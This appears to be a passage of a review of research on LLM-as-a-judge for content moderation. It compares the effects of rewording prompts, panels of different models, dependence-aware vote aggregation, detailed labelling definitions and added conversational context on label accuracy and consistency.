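Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models score texts with a standard prompt and four paraphrases of it, at near-zero temperature. The tasks included judging summaries, conversations and answers to questions, but not toxicity or discrimination.

Repeated runs with identical prompts had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.89. Across the five wordings, agreement averaged only 0.40 in the main results table. Rewording therefore changed many scores that repeated calls at the original temperature would not have changed. But when the researchers kept the prompt fixed and raised the temperature to 0.7, agreement fell to 0.39, so resampling can produce about as much variation as rewording.

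For three datasets, the researchers could compare the scores with human ones. The table gives the correlations:

| Dataset | Standard prompt alone | Most common of five scores | Average of five scores | Only items where over half the scores agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Taking the most common score, the graded version of a majority vote, did worse than the standard prompt on two of the three datasets, while averaging did better on all three. The last column has the highest correlations but excludes every item on which the five wordings did not agree. When the researchers included those items at their average scores, the correlations were 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, which beats plain averaging only on Upheld.

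Averaging five noisy scores usually improves a correlation, whatever the source of the noise. Subasic and colleagues did not compare their five wordings with five samples from one wording, and they acknowledge that some of the gain may come from repeated judging. The study is therefore good evidence that wording matters, but only weak evidence that voting over wordings works better than resampling.

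The gain is probably smaller for moderation. On yes-or-no tasks, the standard prompt gave the consensus label 94.7 percent of the time, so a vote over the five wordings could change accuracy by at most about five points. The researchers advise against using the vote for such tasks.

Changing the instructions doesn't change the text being judged, so a judge that overreacts to the word "you" in a comment, as Claude Haiku did in Yue's study, may do so under every wording. Rewording can also introduce errors. In Liu's test with eight wordings of one question, a vote of three was less accurate than a single call with the plain version.

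### Combining different models

A different model may not make the same systematic errors as the first. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested this in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* by combining ten models, four rating scales and three levels of prompt detail into 120 possible judges. Each judge rated 521 sentences for toxicity, and 15 people rated every sentence on a scale from 1 to 7.

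The researchers then averaged the ratings of judges in groups of three. They measured bias as how far a judge's ratings were above or below the human ratings on average over all the sentences. Groups of three different models had 34.6 percent less bias than single judges when the prompts and scales could also differ, and 18.6 percent less when all three models used the same prompt and scale.

Varying only the model reduced bias more than varying only the scale, once the researchers removed one faulty scale. That scale ran from −3 to 3 and made judges rate toxicity too high. With it included, varying only the scale reduced bias by 25.2 percent, more than varying only the model did, but nearly all of that reduction came from the other scales diluting its effect. Without it, the reduction was 4.6 percent.

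Resampling cannot provide this reduction in bias, because three calls to the same judge would have the same expected bias as one. However, some reduction was guaranteed. The average of three biases can't be further from zero than their average distance from zero, and it is closer whenever some are positive and others negative.

If every model had an equally large bias and was as likely to rate too high as too low, groups of three would halve that bias. The actual reduction was 18.6 percent, which suggests that most models err in the same direction on toxicity when given the same prompt and scale.

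Reducing bias also doesn't necessarily improve the labels. A judge that rates half the sentences a point too high and the other half a point too low has no bias, even though every rating is wrong. The average judge's bias on toxicity was only 0.16 points, while its ratings of individual sentences were off by 0.61 points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff do not report how much the groups reduced the error on individual sentences.

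#### A panel on mental-health crises

Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) measured in *CRADLE BENCH* whether a panel of models gets more labels right. Mental health professionals labelled 600 Reddit posts for seven kinds of crisis (passive suicidal thoughts, active suicidal thoughts, self-harm, rape, sexual harassment, domestic violence and child abuse) and noted whether each crisis was past or ongoing. Three models each labelled the same posts once, at a temperature of zero.

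The majority label of the three models matched the professionals' labels exactly on 84.5 percent of the posts. Individually, Claude Sonnet 4 matched them on 82.2 percent, GPT-5 on 81.8 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 78.2 percent. The majority vote beat the average model by 3.8 points and Claude by 2.3 points, or 14 posts. The models split two to one on 163 posts, and if Claude was outvoted on a third of those, its 14-post deficit would be borderline statistically significant.

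Many of these labels depend on more than keywords. For instance, whether a post describes passive or active suicidal thoughts depends on whether the writer has a plan. The panel still gained from voting, so context-dependence alone does not prevent voting from helping. However, the professionals labelled only what was explicit in a post, so the necessary facts were usually in the text. The result therefore shows that voting can help when meaning is implied or complicated, but does not show whether it helps when the judge never receives the necessary facts.

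Some mistakes survived the vote because two of the three models made them. In one post, the writer described being pressured to undress, at about age seven, by a boy of 11 or 12. GPT and Claude both labelled this as child abuse as well as sexual harassment, although the guidelines reserve the child abuse label for adult perpetrators.

The reference labels are slightly biased towards the panel. An expert rechecked 131 posts because the original labels differed from those of GPT and Claude, but did not recheck posts where the models agreed with a mistaken label. This probably raised the scores of GPT, Claude and the panel, so it affects their lead over Gemini more than the panel's lead over Claude.

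#### Nine voters with different training

*Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* describes a more elaborate panel that labelled German tweets from a right-wing extremist network. Nine voters decide each label, in three groups that differ in the underlying model, the training method or the range of labels they learned. Unlike the other judges in this section, these voters were trained on labelled tweets for the task.

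The panel came first on all four parts of the competition. The competition used macro-F1, which averages F1 over the labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones. The hidden test has no scores for single voters, but the team also tested its models on training tweets that they had not yet seen. The table compares the best single model's average over five such rounds with a vote of three models, one from each group:

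| Task | Panel, hidden test | Best single model, validation | Vote of three, validation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to action | 89.6 | 86.6 | 87.5 | +0.9 |
| Attacks on the democratic order | 71.6 | 68.2 | 71.7 | +3.5 |
| Violence | 54.8 | 54.3 | 57.2 | +2.9 |
| Defamation | 83.0 | 81.5 | 81.9 | +0.4 |

Majority voting helped most in classifying violence and attacks on the democratic order. The violence task requires distinguishing between threatening, calling for, approving of and glorifying violence, which all use similar words, so its improvement fits badly with the idea that voting helps mainly when vocabulary determines the label. But voting doesn't seem to help mainly when vocabulary is insufficient either, because defamation depends on a legal standard and improved least.

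The number and rarity of the labels could also explain the pattern. The two tasks with large gains have four and six labels, several very rare, while the other two are yes-or-no decisions. The comparison is also rough because the team chose its panels by validation score, and on the violence task the panels with the best validation scores did worse on the hidden test.

The team attributes the panel's success to voters that make different errors. Its evidence is that the nine voters agreed little when labeling attacks on the democratic order, scoring 0.14 on a chance-corrected scale. But three of those voters were trained only on the harmful and critical labels and cannot answer "nothing", the right answer for about 87 percent of the training tweets. They are bound to disagree with the others on most tweets, so the low agreement is not good evidence of independent errors.

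Training mattered more than voting. Averaged over the four tasks, the largest model in the pool scored about 20 points higher after training than with an optimised prompt.

### Why panels share errors, and how to weight them

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, have similar designs and often receive the same prompt. If they learn the same false association, their agreement comes from making the same mistake.

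Suppose judges A and B always give the same answer and are right 70 percent of the time, while judge C is right 80 percent of the time and its errors are independent of theirs. A majority vote always follows A and B, so it is 70 percent accurate. Giving more accurate judges more weight does not help if the weights assume independence, because A and B together still outweigh C. If harmful and harmless items are equally common, the best rule counts A and B as one judge and follows C, which makes it 80 percent accurate.

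Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, extend this idea to judges that are only partly alike. An Ising model, which physicists first used to describe magnets, represents how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together. If J is 1 when a judge flags the item and 0 otherwise, the log odds that the item is harmful are

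$$b_0 + \sum_j a_j J_j + \sum_{j<k} b_{jk} J_j J_k$$

Each a is the weight of one judge's flag, and each b with two subscripts adjusts the total when those two judges both flag the item. If judges A and B are near copies, that adjustment can cancel most of the second flag's weight. The constant b₀ depends partly on how common harmful items are. The rule flags the item when the total is zero or more.

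A simpler version of the model assumes that judges depend on each other in the same way for harmful and harmless items. The pair terms then drop out, leaving an ordinary weighted vote whose weights and cutoff account for that dependence. In both versions, the method estimates the model's parameters from unlabelled votes by alternately guessing the labels and refitting the model.

Six models judged about 4,000 news comments for toxicity at a temperature of zero. The same votes gave very different accuracies depending on how the researchers combined them:

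| Rule | Accuracy on toxicity |
|---|---|
| Plain majority | 69% |
| Weighted vote that assumes independence | 72% |
| Simpler Ising model | 77% |
| Full Ising model | 79% |

This result separates lexicality from shared error better than the other panel studies do. Allowing for dependence between judges raised accuracy on toxicity by ten points over a plain majority, even though toxicity is the standard example of a lexical category. It also raised accuracy by ten points on judging whether a passage answers a question and by eight on judging whether a summary is accurate, two tasks where words alone rarely decide the answer.

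However, the comments were not a typical sample, because the researchers drew equal numbers from four levels of human agreement. On half of them, between a quarter and three quarters of the raters had said "toxic". Models would probably make fewer errors to correct on obvious insults. Some of the gain may come from a better cutoff, which would help if the models flag more comments than people do.

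The method helps less with repeated calls to one judge. Those calls are interchangeable, so they all get the same weight, and the total depends only on how many of them flagged the item. Allowing for dependence between calls can change how many flags are needed for a positive label, but it cannot distinguish two items with the same number of flags.

### Writing a longer definition

Short definitions leave many cases open, and each model classifies them differently. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) replaces one-paragraph definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with long rule documents. The harassment document, which has over 300 lines, limits the label to cases with a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour, and gives rulings on borderline cases such as workplace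 criticism.

Six models labelled 1,200 chatbot conversations per category under each kind of definition, once for what the user intended and once for what the conversation contained. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about the user's intent, per 1,000 conversations, after an adjustment for how rare harmful conversations are in practice:

| Category | One-paragraph definition | Detailed definition |
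|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Non-violent crime | 10.1 | 1.6 |
| Hate speech | 2.7 | 0.4 |

Berlin and Swanda labelled each conversation once per model and definition, so they did not measure how often a model's label changes between runs. The formula at the start of this section implies that the rate at which two models disagree with themselves, on average, cannot exceed the rate at which they disagree with each other. Voting cannot raise accuracy by more than this self-disagreement rate. For harassment, repeated sampling could therefore gain at most 2.4 points with the short definition and 0.1 points with the long one, averaged over the two models.

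Part of the drop in disagreement occurs simply because the judges flag fewer conversations. The harassment document's rule is to flag a conversation only when every required element is unambiguously present, so judges flag very few. Two judges that each flag 2 conversations in 1,000 can disagree on at most 4, however inaccurate their judgments are.

#### Consistent and still wrong

Accuracy improved less than consistency. On *HarmBench*, a set of harmful requests, F1 against human labels rose from 0.47 with the first version of the harassment document to 0.65 with a later one. The published error rates imply that the first version caught about 14 of 40 harassment cases and the later one about 21.

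A definition can cause shared errors. The first version of the definition excluded political criticism of public figures. Of its 26 misses, 17 were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians, which human annotators generally considered harassment. A judge that follows the definition faithfully will repeat such an error on every call, as will a panel of such judges, so only changing the definition can correct it.

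A longer definition can make clearer which label the rules require by choosing one reading of a boundary. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) collects published definitions that make different choices. One counts negative generalisations about any group as hate speech and gives "all poor people are stupid" as an example. Another requires abuse of a protected group, and many lists of protected groups leave out the poor. A judge that applied each definition perfectly could therefore give that sentence opposite labels.

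A platform with its own policy is trying to choose one reading of "hateful". If a researcher instead wants to know what people find hateful, high consistency may only mean that every judge has adopted the same contested view.

Detailed rules do not make it possible to classify conversations by their wording alone, either. When the strongest models still disagreed, most of the conversations in a hand-checked sample were ambiguous, and the models relied on different rules in the same document. Weaker models had a different problem. When the small GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with Claude Opus, Nano had flagged the conversation in 93 percent of cases. Even with 300 lines of instructions, it often reacted to harmful keywords and ignored the exceptions.

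### Showing the judge the conversation

Definitions cannot supply facts about the situation, such as whether "We were hoping for someone younger" comes from an employer or a casting director, but adding the previous message might.

Most automatic systems still classify comments in isolation, according to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026). Adding context to older classifiers had mixed results. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews studies in which article titles or earlier comments raised F1 by two to six points, and others in which generic context made little difference or hurt performance.

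*Words Like Knives* (2025) tested two kinds of context with language models. Three models rated single turns from simulated arguments between partners, relatives or friends on a four-point scale of how harmful they were to the listener. They saw the turn alone, then the turn with the whole conversation, and then both with a backstory about the relationship. Some backstories made a character look better and others made the same character look worse. These are the F1 scores against human ratings:

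| Model and backstory | Turn alone | With conversation | With conversation and backstory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, favourable | 43.6 | 46.0 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o, unfavourable | 41.6 | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, favourable | 42.7 | 48.1 | 49.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, unfavourable | 43.8 | 52.8 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, favourable | 42.7 | 46.0 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, unfavourable | 42.1 | 45.3 | 37.4 |

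Including the conversation raised the score in all six comparisons, by about four points on average. This supports the idea that missing context causes some of the errors, although even the best score was low.

The human raters had read the backstory, and it changed their ratings, so a judge without it lacked information that the reference labels depend on. Yet an unfavourable backstory lowered Llama's score by 15 points and Gemini's by 8. The paper suggests that these models may have treated the backstory as excusing harmful remarks, but its error analysis points the other way, since both models rated turns as more harmful than people did when the backstory was unfavourable. They probably rated harmless remarks as harmful because the backstory made the speaker look bad.

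Added context can therefore replace one shared error with another. The model no longer errs because it doesn't know a fact, but it may give that fact too much weight. It may also react just as strongly to words in the text. Haiku's labels still exaggerated toxicity in deep replies even when Haiku could see the comment being answered.

The models ran once at a temperature of zero, so the experiment doesn't show whether context made their answers more or less variable. Either is possible. For example, if the judge labels the remark about someone younger correctly in 80 percent of calls once it knows the situation, majority voting can bring its accuracy close to 100 percent. Without the context, the judge in the earlier example could reach only 70 percent, however many votes it had. In that case context and voting work best together. If context instead makes the judge give the same answer every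 time, voting adds nothing, whether that answer is right or wrong.

### Comparing the changes at equal cost

Most of these experiments compare several different judgments with a single one. A researcher would have to compare them with the same number of repeated samples to find out whether the differences between the judgments matter. For example, the researcher would compare five wordings with five samples from one wording, and three models with three samples from the best of them.

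With four calls per item, a researcher could ask twice with each of two wordings, or twice with each of two models, and use the formula for D₁₂ to separate ordinary variation from the effect of the change. Reference labels would then show whether the change improves accuracy.

A test of the hypothesis about lexical boundaries needs four kinds of text from one category: plain insults, implied insults, harmless texts with alarming words, and harmless texts without them. If context-dependence makes errors persist, resampling should help on the plain insults and fail on the implied ones. If misleading cues are an equally important cause, resampling should also fail on the harmless texts with alarming words, and changing the model should help as much on those texts as on the implied insults.
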